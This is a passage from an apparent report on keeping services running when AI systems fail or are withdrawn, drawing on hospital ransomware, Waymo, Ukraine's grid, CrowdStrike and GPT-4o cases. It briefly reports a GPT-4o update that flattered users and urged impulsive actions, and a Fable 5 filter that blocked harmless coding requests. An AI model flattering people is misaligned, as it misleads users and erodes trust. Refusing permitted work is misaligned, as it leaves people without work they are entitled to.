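The hospital next traces everything that the service and its fallback need. Suppose staff can sort scans by reading the request forms, but the forms are in an electronic record that uses the same login service as the AI software. If the login service fails, the hospital loses both the software and the forms. Engineers call this a **common-cause failure**, one event that disables both the main system and its backup. A printed copy of each urgent request would remove that dependency.

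The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list shared services that can cause trouble when an operator isolates its vital systems. They include login and address-lookup services, storage, backups, security certificates and the time signals that keep computers' clocks in step. An operator may discover that several separate control systems all take the time from the same corporate server. According to TechInformed, CISA has asked suppliers of industrial control systems to identify anything in their contracts and licensing that would block isolation or recovery. For example, a program that must check its licence online could stop working on an isolated network.

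Some dependencies lie further up the supply chain, where customers cannot see them. After the September outages, SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" that its Memphis failure had affected. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence or because of an unnoticed shared dependency. A customer that buys from two AI companies should ask both whose data centres they use.

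An organisation can also depend on AI inside the products it buys from vendors. When the government suspended Fable 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their sales platforms and coding tools might be sending requests to the model. It advised them to review their arrangements with vendors and record any substitute model they used. Equipment makers are also building AI into their products, and some of it needs an internet connection. CISA and its partners recommend that buyers have suppliers disclose what AI a product contains and where the models run. They also recommend a contract that lets the operator decide when to disable AI features.

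AI tools that staff adopt themselves are harder to find because there may be no contract. A scheduler may use a free chatbot account to draft the night rota, and nobody else knows until the account stops working. The December principles recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and logging network traffic to AI services. The logs would show the scheduler's chatbot use on a hospital computer but not on a personal phone, so managers should also ask staff what they could not finish tomorrow without AI, and make clear that nobody will be punished for the answer.

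Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) cites a poll of more than 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, in which 74% said losing their main AI vendor would disrupt operations. Of those who had tried to move to another vendor, 58% said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. Zapier has an interest in such findings because it sells tools for connecting different companies' software. Executives' impressions are also weaker evidence than a test.

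The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend periodically isolating all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not reveal everything they rely on. For example, if the hospital switches off only its scan-sorting software, staff may cope because the emergency department's AI is still drafting notes, which frees a nurse to help. If both tools use the same supplier, an outage there would stop both, and the nurse would no longer be free.

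### Triggers

A **trigger** is a condition, set in advance, that switches the work to the fallback. The joint guidance gives the example of a fictitious electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five stages as a threat grows. It first stops remote workers from reaching the control systems, and then stops remote access from its own offices. Next, it cuts all links between control systems and other networks. It then cuts the less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. Each stage has its own trigger, so the company can take the less disruptive precautions early without interrupting its business over every alarm, though it must still be able to reach the last stage.

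An AI system can be withdrawn in stages too. The hospital might first stop the software from reordering the queue automatically, then let staff see its suggestions only after they have sorted the scans themselves, and finally switch it off.

For AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance falls below a set level, but they leave the numbers to operators. An outage needs only a simple rule, such as switching to the fallback after ten minutes without a response. A threshold for gradual deterioration is harder to set. Suppose the software normally places 2% of bleeds too low in the queue, and the hospital decides to switch it off if this happens to three or more of the last 40 bleeds. Software that was still working normally would meet that threshold by chance in about 5% of batches of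 40. If it deteriorated and misplaced 15% of bleeds, it would meet the threshold in about 95% of batches. But a hospital that sees two bleeds a day needs 20 days to collect 40 cases. A stricter rule would detect deterioration sooner but raise more false alarms, which a hospital can tolerate if using its fallback causes little disruption.

Some problems won't show up in the numbers, so staff should also be able to act when the AI's output conflicts with what they can see. The December principles suggest training operators to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, though they don't say how much practice would prevent this.

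An organisation also needs a trigger for going back to the AI. A hospital that returned to Claude as soon as Anthropic reported a fix on 25 March might have had to switch away again within an hour and a half. The restored system may also behave differently. Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic acknowledged blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Running the AI alongside the manual process for a while would reveal such changes before anyone relied on it again.

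### Who may switch the AI off

A trigger is little use if the only person allowed to act on it is unavailable at night. In a hospital, whoever runs the night queue should be able to switch to manual sorting without asking the IT department or the supplier. A more senior person can then decide how long to stay on the fallback. Security staff need to investigate, but they shouldn't be able to delay an urgent safety decision.

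The person also needs a practical way to do it. CISA and its partners recommend that operators' safety and incident plans include ways to bypass or replace an AI system, and that operators make sure AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual control. The instructions should be on paper because staff may not be able to open the shared drive. The July guidance recommends a secure offline copy of the isolation plan for the same reason.

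People who take over from the software will often have more to do at first than later. If staff stop trusting it when 30 unread scans are waiting, they must sort all 30 again while four more arrive each hour. At three minutes a scan, one person would need almost two hours to catch up, and three people would need just over half an hour. The hospital can run its night queue with one part-time sorter, but it may need to call in two more people for the first hour to meet its 40-minute target.

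### The 72-hour proposal

Under one proposal from the AI safety community, an institution would have to prove that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. The proposal's main measure is "time to safe manual control", which is how long staff take to bring the work within safe limits after the AI is shut off. A chemical plant might set a target of 30 minutes and test it in a simulation or a controlled drill. The plant would also measure how many errors staff make without AI and what share of staff have taken part in such drills.

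The proposal includes a scenario in which operators switch off an AI system that has helped run a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it could take considerably longer, and one junior operator has only seen operation without the AI in training slides. The scenario is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how long a real plant would take, but it shows why a plant should measure the time instead of relying on its operators' estimates.

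Seventy-two hours is a useful length for a first test. It is more than seven times as long as the longest Claude outage described above and covers nine eight-hour shifts, so an institution cannot pass by relying on its best crew. But it is far shorter than the suspension of Fable 5, the Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude or the "weeks to months" in CI Fortify. An institution that passes has shown that it can survive an outage, but would need a different plan if its supplier withdrew the AI for good.

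## Choosing what takes over when the AI stops

Once a hospital has set its service target, it can check which fallbacks would meet that target. In the scan example, a radiologist has to see every suspected stroke or bleed within 40 minutes. A fallback that takes an hour to start will miss the target for the first patient, however well it works afterwards. A fallback that sorts three scans an hour will fall behind if four arrive in that time.

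### The options compared

The hospital could switch to a second AI model from another supplier, or return to an older version of the one it uses. An ordinary program could apply fixed rules, such as moving every scan that the referring doctor marked urgent to the top of the list. Staff could sort the scans themselves, using the hospital's normal software or paper. The hospital could also reduce the service, for instance by accepting only urgent scans and sending other patients elsewhere. Finally, it could make a safe stop, halting the work in a state that does no harm.

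The entries in this table are rough judgements, and an organisation would get better figures from a drill.

| Fallback | Time to take over | Output | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI model | Seconds to minutes, if already connected | Near normal | Subscription and regular testing | It fails along with the main model, or makes unfamiliar errors |
| Older version | Minutes, if still installed | Near normal | Storage, licences and security fixes | It cannot read newer data, or the supplier withdraws it too |
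| Fixed rules | Seconds | Full volume, with cruder decisions | Low | A case arrives that the rules did not anticipate |
| People with ordinary software | Minutes to an hour | As much as the staff can handle | High: salaries and practice | Too few people, or people out of practice |
| People with paper | An hour or more | Lower still | The same staff, plus forms | Staff cannot look up records, and sheets go astray |
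| Reduced service | Minutes to hours | Urgent cases only | Low until used | The places that take the other cases are full |
| Safe stop | Seconds to minutes | None | Low until used | Stopping causes harm of its own |

An organisation can combine several fallbacks because they start at different speeds. The hospital's old program could sort scans by urgency code within seconds, and a trained person could be reading the request forms ten minutes later. The program would sort poorly whenever a doctor had forgotten to enter the code, but it would only have to cover those ten minutes. If the outage lasted more than a day, the hospital could send routine patients elsewhere.

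### When people cannot do the task

If only the AI can find certain signs of disease, neither manual option will work, but the other five may. A second model or an older version would preserve most of the output if it runs somewhere the failure has not affected. An older version is therefore most useful if the hospital can run it on its own machines.

Fixed rules can help only if somebody can write down a simpler, cruder version of the task. The hospital might, for example, offer an older and less sensitive test to patients above a certain age and postpone everyone else. This would also be a reduced service. Whether stopping is safe depends on the activity. A lift can stop at the nearest floor, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. An activity with no safe stop and no cruder method needs a second automatic system, which is useful only if it keeps working when the main one fails.

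### Two systems that fail together

Suppose two AI products are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

If a tenth of each product's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone takes both down 0.1% of the time. Each product is also down 0.9% of the time from unrelated causes, and those failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. Together, both products are down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, which is eleven times the figure for independent failures. Making either product more reliable in other ways would hardly help, because both would still be down for almost nine hours a year even if neither ever failed on its own.

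Two products on the same cloud service or underlying model may share far more than a tenth of their failures. For example, two companies might sell scan-sorting software under different names but send every scan to the same model. If half their failures are shared, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, so buying the second product removes only half the downtime. If the supplier has to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, both products stop until the suspension ends. If the products used different models in the same data centre, withdrawing one model would stop only one of them, but a fire in the building would stop both.

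Customers rarely know what share of failures two products have in common, but they can calculate the most they could tolerate. To keep joint downtime under four hours a year, the two products in this example could share no more than about 3.6% of their failures. That limit is hard to meet when both services may use the same cloud, network or login provider. Customers of a failed service may also all switch to its competitor at once and overload it.

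A fallback that works differently from the AI usually shares fewer causes of failure with it. Printed request forms, for example, would have remained usable after the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. These calculations also cover only downtime, but two models that learned from similar data may miss the same bleed while both appear to be working.

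### The backlog after an outage

A fallback that does less work than the AI leaves a backlog, and clearing it can take longer than the outage itself. Suppose 100 cases arrive each hour and people can handle 30 of them. The backlog grows by 70 an hour, so 420 cases are waiting after a six-hour outage. If the restored system can process 120 cases an hour while 100 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour. Clearing it takes 21 hours, so the disruption lasts 27 hours.

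The time needed to clear the backlog depends largely on spare capacity after the system returns. If the system could process 160 cases an hour, the backlog would clear in 7 hours; at 110 it would take 42, and at exactly 100 it would never clear. AI software can often work through a queue quickly, but that doesn't help if people have to finish each case. The scan software could re-sort 420 scans in moments, but radiologists would still have to read them.

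Sending cases elsewhere during the outage also helps. If the organisation diverts 50 of the 100 hourly cases, the backlog grows by only 20 an hour, reaches 120 and clears in 6 hours.

The order in which staff handle cases also matters. If they take cases in order of arrival, someone who arrives just under two hours into the outage waits more than four hours. If they can identify urgent cases and take them first, those cases won't wait long, provided fewer than 30 arrive an hour. An organisation with a weak fallback therefore needs, above all, a quick way to recognise urgent work.

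### Driverless taxis in San Francisco's power cut

A backlog can also form when the fallback is working normally but demand for it jumps. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a human employee to confirm that it may go.

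Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune described cars stopping in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

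In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, each car needs help once every ten hours, so staff receive 50 requests an hour. At a minute each, one person can answer them all. If a citywide power cut makes every car ask for help twice an hour, there are 1,000 requests an hour, enough work for 17 people. Staffing based on an ordinary day is too low for this because it relies on cars needing help at different times.

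The power cut may also have weakened the connection between the cars and the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the networks. If both contributed, the same outage increased the need for human help and made that help harder to reach.

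Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Stopping is sensible for one confused car on a quiet street, but many stopped cars can block a city. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. It suggested that this is hard if the company treats each car as independent.

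The company has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Having the AI decide more by itself reduces the load on the human fallback and should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check on the car's judgement.

### Hospitals on paper

Ransomware attacks on hospitals provide the best evidence of what happens when people have to go back to paper. Criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment to unlock them. The hospital loses access to its records, test results and messages all at once, which is more disruptive than losing a single AI tool.

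On 13 October 2021 an attack locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed Israeli hospital that had worked almost entirely without paper. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff coped. Staff ran only critical laboratory tests, labelled the tubes by hand and phoned the results through. Doctors photographed scans with their smartphones for radiologists to assess. Two midwives checked each newborn's identity. The hospital had senior doctors decide who needed tests or a bed, and at first it postponed all elective procedures.

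As well as using paper, the hospital gave the wards laptops with mobile internet, which let staff read patients' histories in a national health record that the attack had not reached. Within two or three days, staff also had a full set of Word templates for admissions, procedures and discharge letters. A hospital could prepare the laptops and templates in advance at little cost.

Abbou and colleagues compared the eight weeks from the attack with the same period in 2019. Average weekly surgeries fell from 243 to 143, and the share of beds in use fell from 83% to 64%. Emergency visits fell from about 2,480 a week to 2,084, partly because news reports and ambulance services were directing patients elsewhere, as the hospital wanted. Heart catheterisations and births did not change significantly. The hospital kept up much of its most urgent work by cutting back on work that could wait, though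 the pandemic makes 2019 an imperfect comparison.

The laboratory system returned in the first week after the attack, the imaging archive in the second, the patient records in the fourth and email in the eighth. Activity rose as the laboratory, records and imaging systems came back. A hospital choosing what to restore first might reasonably start with those three.

Activity figures don't measure harm to patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines whether ransomware attacks harmed patients, using claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital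 rose by 34–38%.

An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explains the method. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers measured the difference between patients who were in hospital on the day of an attack and those who had left in the previous five weeks, then compared it with the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked. Patients already in hospital are the most informative group because the attack could not have influenced their decision to come or the hospital's decision to admit them.

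The working paper estimated that deaths in hospital rose by 21% relative to other hospitals in the same state, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and by 36% relative to hospitals attacked later. That is roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 patients. The increase was larger in the attacks that caused the most disruption. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, possibly because some of the patients were likely to die soon anyway or because the data were too noisy to show a lasting effect.

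Other studies show where the displaced patients went. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments near hospitals under a month-long attack. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during it, and waiting times and ambulance arrivals increased. The working paper found no overall increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but an overall result can miss harm to a small group. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who went to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%.

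Reduced service therefore depends on nearby hospitals having spare capacity. Straw and colleagues also cite research showing that rural hospitals under attack were four to seven times farther from the nearest unaffected hospital than urban ones were. If every hospital in a region sorted scans with the same AI product, an outage could leave none of them able to take the others' patients.

Not every attack does this much damage. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions a day during the 2017 attack. Total activity across all hospital trusts, infected or not, did not change significantly.

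Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and collected social media reports, which describe many small failures that a plan could anticipate. Staff lost access to instructions for urgent conditions that were kept on the hospital's internal website. Doctors reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory. When the call alarms failed, some nurses gave patients bells and whistles, which were less effective but needed no network.

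### Ukraine's power companies after the 2015 cyberattack

Ukraine's power companies recovered much faster by sending people to operate equipment by hand. On 23 December 2015, attackers entered the control systems of three regional companies within 30 minutes of one another and remotely opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect substations to the network. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff.

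SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how the attackers also tried to disable the companies' means of recovery. They wiped the operators' computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. At at least one company, they scheduled the backup power supply to switch off. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report that their power was out. The earlier calculation's estimate of shared failures assumes accidents, but an attacker will look for whatever the main system and its backup have in common and may disable both.

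Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and reclosed the breakers by hand, which the attackers could not prevent. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers. It restored power to all of them by 18:56, about three and a half hours after the attack began. All three companies restored service within three to six hours, according to SANS, a computer security training organisation.

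The companies took much longer to return to normal operation. CISA found that all three were still running under constraints two months later. Customers had power, but the work was riskier because the companies lacked some of the automatic monitoring and control they had relied on.

This success was partly due to the nature of the work. A local electricity network keeps delivering power if its control computers fail, unless something opens a breaker, so the crews mostly had to restore a stable arrangement once. But a hospital queue keeps growing, and staff have to keep working through it for as long as the AI is down.

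SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large areas this way. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a bill of that name, noted that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did. Both points are plausible, but neither document measures how quickly a US utility could do the same.

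### Simple and hand-operated backstops

A group of US senators introduced a bill on this problem in 2016, a few months after the attack. Congress passed a version of it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required the Department of Energy to set up a two-year pilot programme in its national laboratories, which energy companies could join voluntarily. The laboratories would look for new kinds of security weakness and evaluate ways of isolating the most critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. The act authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, but it gave nobody new power to require such controls.

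The Department of Energy formed a task force of companies, manufacturers, researchers and officials, according to its *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*. The best-known result is a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which the Department of Energy (2022) published in June. Under the strategy, engineers should consider attacks while they are still designing a system, decide which consequences it must never allow, and then choose how to prevent them. Their options include manual controls and leaving out digital functions, according to Industrial Cyber's *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle*.

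Idaho National Laboratory gives the example of a water utility that wants to control a remote pump station through a cloud service, which would save a good deal of labour. The design team realises that an attacker could take over the service and start and stop the pumps, so the utility postpones the purchase until it can reduce that risk to almost nothing. The utility could reason the same way about letting an AI system run the pumps.

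Simple devices can serve as backstops in two ways. A hand-operated valve or breaker lets people do the work when the computer cannot, and a physical limit prevents the worst outcome whatever the computer does. For example, a float switch wired directly to a pump can cut its power when the tank is full, even if faulty software is signaling it to keep running. The switch needs no trained operator during a failure, but it protects only against the danger it was designed for, and someone has to check that it still moves.

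Hand-operated devices also need people to reach them. Suppose a utility has ten crews and each visit to a substation takes 45 minutes, including the drive. The crews can reclose the breakers at 30 substations in two and a quarter hours, but would need more than 22 hours for 300. A utility that keeps every manual control but cuts its crews may therefore still leave customers without power overnight.

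## Introducing AI in stages and keeping a way back

A hospital that introduces AI scan software gradually can find faults while they affect few patients and retain for longer its ability to work without AI. In a **staged rollout**, an organisation first gives a new system a small share of cases, then expands its use in steps, deciding at each one whether to continue, wait or go back.

### Four stages

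At first, the scan software sorts the queue while staff work as usual, and nobody sees its results until later. Next, staff sort the scans themselves, then look at the software's suggestions and change their order if they agree. After that, the software sorts the live queue on a few shifts, perhaps one in twenty, and the hospital raises that share in steps.

| Stage | What the hospital measures | What stops the rollout | What must stay in place |
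|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside, without effect | How many strokes and bleeds the software places too low | It misplaces more of them than staff do | The whole manual process, which still does the work |
| Advice only | How often staff change their order, and whether they were right to | Staff accept wrong suggestions, or sorting slows down | A record of the order staff chose before seeing the advice |
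| Small share of live cases | Minutes until a radiologist sees each urgent scan, with and without AI | An urgent scan misses the 40-minute target because of the software | A trained sorter on every AI shift, able to switch the software off |
| Wider use | The same, plus backlogs, complaints and how fast staff sort by hand | Results worsen as the share grows | The previous version, the old contracts and some shifts without AI |

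The hospital should write down the stopping conditions before each stage begins, because after months of preparation the people in charge will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Running alongside is the easiest stage to reverse, but the hospital has to measure the right thing. The sepsis tool that used doctors' antibiotic prescriptions as an input would have looked good in a silent trial that counted only correct alerts. Comparing the time of each alert with the time a doctor first suspected sepsis would have shown how many came too late to be useful.

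A silent trial also doesn't show how people react to the software, so in the next stage the software gives advice. For the live stage, the hospital should choose the shifts at random, because managers who try the software only on quiet weekday mornings will learn little about how it works on Saturday nights.

Once the software sorts the queue on every shift, the hospital has nothing to compare it with. If patients with bleeds then wait longer, nobody can tell whether the software or a busier emergency department is the cause. Running one shift in twenty without AI preserves the comparison and gives staff practice at sorting the queue themselves. But if the software is better, patients on those shifts get a worse service.

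### How long a trial has to run

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day in a trial, and one in 2,000 is badly wrong. The chance that all the decisions on the first day are sound is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. Staff who notice every bad decision therefore have only a 39% chance of seeing one that day. Reaching 95% takes about 5,990 decisions, or six days. If staff notice only half of the bad decisions, the chance on the first day falls to 22%, and reaching 95% takes twelve days.

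When a trial ends without any failures, statisticians use the **rule of three** to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. After n cases with no failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. Six thousand decisions without a failure therefore suggest a rate below about one in 2,000.

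Only relevant cases count towards n. If the hospital sees two bleeds a day and the software places all 60 correctly in a month, it could still be misplacing up to 5% of bleeds. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 bleeds, all placed correctly, or five months, no matter how many scans of healthy patients the software sorted in that time.

A staged rollout limits how many bad decisions a service makes while people are responding to a fault, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions needed to find the fault. Suppose the full service makes 100,000 decisions a day and a fault affects one in 2,000. The fault would appear after about half an hour on average at full scale, and after two days in a trial on 1% of cases. If people then take three days to recognise the problem and agree to act on it, the full service makes 150 bad decisions in that time, while the trial makes one or two.

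These calculations assume that the trial cases resemble later ones, and the trial misses some faults because they don't. A trial in June won't include the winter flu season. Other faults appear only at scale. Waymo's confirmation requests worked in small power cuts but overwhelmed its staff in a citywide one. Delayed harm is even harder to detect. If doctors typically discover a missed bleed three months later, a one-month trial will end with a clean record whether or not the software is safe. Waiting longer between steps helps, but it delays the benefits of wider use.

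### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates that told the software which new attack patterns to look for went to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. The company sent these out quickly because a day's delay could leave customers open to a new attack for a day.

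At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update of this second kind, and Windows computers began to crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch dating from February. A new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. In every test, and in the first four releases that used the rule type, CrowdStrike had set the 21st field to accept any value, so the software never tried to read it. The July update required a particular value in that field, which made the software read past the end of its data and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it was also designed on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

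The four earlier successes had helped persuade the company that the new update was safe. Many computers had run those releases, but each release gave them all the same instructions, so for this kind of fault there had been only four trials. At the same 95% standard, four trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as just over 50%.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed, many of which needed repair by hand, according to Heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025). Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but their users included hospitals and airlines. After ten days, about 99% of the usual number of computers running the software were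 back online.

A staged release starting with a few hundred machines would almost certainly have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed soon after receiving the update. CrowdStrike now sends these updates to a small group first, then to progressively wider ones, pausing at each step to collect data. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can put test machines first and critical ones last, or lock their systems to a particular version. The software can also detect repeated crashes and move the computer into a safe mode without human help, which addresses some of the problems that withdrawing the update could not fix.

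An AI customer can have the same gap in its defences. A supplier may change a model's standing instructions or safety filter without issuing a new version, and this may alter the output as much as a new version would. If the hospital tests new versions in stages but accepts these other changes immediately, a bad change will affect every scan at once.

### A trial that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company ran a small live trial before updating GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began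 a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the trial, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and how they used the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It released the update because of the trial results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

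A longer trial would probably not have helped, because people often like being agreed with and more users would have produced more approval. A trial can stop a bad rollout only if at least one of its measures gets worse when the system does harm. OpenAI also finished releasing the update to all its users on Friday, then spent two days monitoring the results. If it had limited the update to a small share of users until Sunday, far fewer people would have received it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when trial results look good, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try updates early.

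### What rollback does not restore

OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't withdraw advice that people had already acted on. Most organisations will have a similar problem with their data. Suppose the hospital's software writes a priority score into each patient's record, and another program uses the scores to book follow-up appointments. If Tuesday's update produces bad scores, reinstalling Monday's version won't remove them or cancel the appointments booked from them. Restoring Monday's copy of the database would remove the scores, but it would also delete every result that staff had entered since.

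The hospital can prepare for this by recording which version produced each score, so that staff can find and correct the bad ones. It should also keep the old data format alongside any new one until it is sure it won't go back to the older version, which may otherwise be unable to read recent records.

After a rollback, staff are also out of practice and neighbouring hospitals still expect fast results. Old contracts may be gone too. An outside firm that the hospital once paid to sort scans at night, for example, may have given its staff other work. It is therefore worth paying for both the old contract and the software at least until the software has been used through a winter.

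### How GPT-4o came back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that there was no notice period and that existing conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 model. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it had returned by 12 August. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal and said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people used in their work.

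Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for practical tasks, and 27% described emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without warning a huge blow. Many objected most to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, so they show why some people objected but not how many of ChatGPT's users did.

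OpenAI could reverse its decision within days partly because it had never stopped running GPT-4o for software developers, who use the models through a separate service. An organisation that has deleted the old system cannot respond to complaints so quickly.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. At the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. The share among users with access was presumably higher, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Business customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

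In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest grew again, peaking around GPT-4o's final retirement. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. OpenAI thought GPT-4o encouraged too much emotional reliance, but the warmth that worried the company was part of what people wanted back. A hospital that withdraws a popular AI tool should expect similar objections from its staff, even if the tool is faulty.

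### Leaving a supplier

GPT-4o's users got no notice the first time it was withdrawn and 15 days the second. Customers of Claude Fable 5 got less than five hours. A hospital needs an exit plan it can carry out whether the supplier leaves or the hospital chooses to. EU law already requires banks to have such plans for important technology suppliers.

The plan depends on **portability**, the ability to take data, instructions and settings to another system. Instructions that staff have refined over a year for one model may work poorly with another. A set of past cases with known answers is more useful, because the hospital can run any replacement on the same 500 scans and see which bleeds it misses. The hospital should keep these cases, and a record of the software's decisions, somewhere the supplier doesn't control.

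An older version of a model is a good fallback only if the supplier still offers the version the developer needs. Developers can often ask for a dated version, which stays the same until the supplier retires it. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to release a dated version with its latest improvements to GPT-4o. Wu found that it had not done so by August 2026. The most recent dated version was from November 2024, and OpenAI had removed the later, undated version in February, so developers who had built products on it could not get it back.

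The exit plan should include a named replacement, a list of everything that has to move and an estimate of how long the move will take. The contract can then require a notice period at least that long, though a contract offers little protection against a government order. The hospital can check the estimate by moving one real but less critical task to the replacement for a week and timing the work. An untested estimate is probably too low, judging by the executives in the Zapier poll who had tried to change vendors.

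### The dispute over Chinese open models

Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that this could become very hard to undo. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

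The chairs write in the report's foreword that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They also say that removing deeply embedded foreign technology would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, took these larger figures to apply to Chinese models once they were established.

The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model that formed part of a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. This was an estimate rather than the result of a test, and DoorDash has an interest in making the change sound easy.

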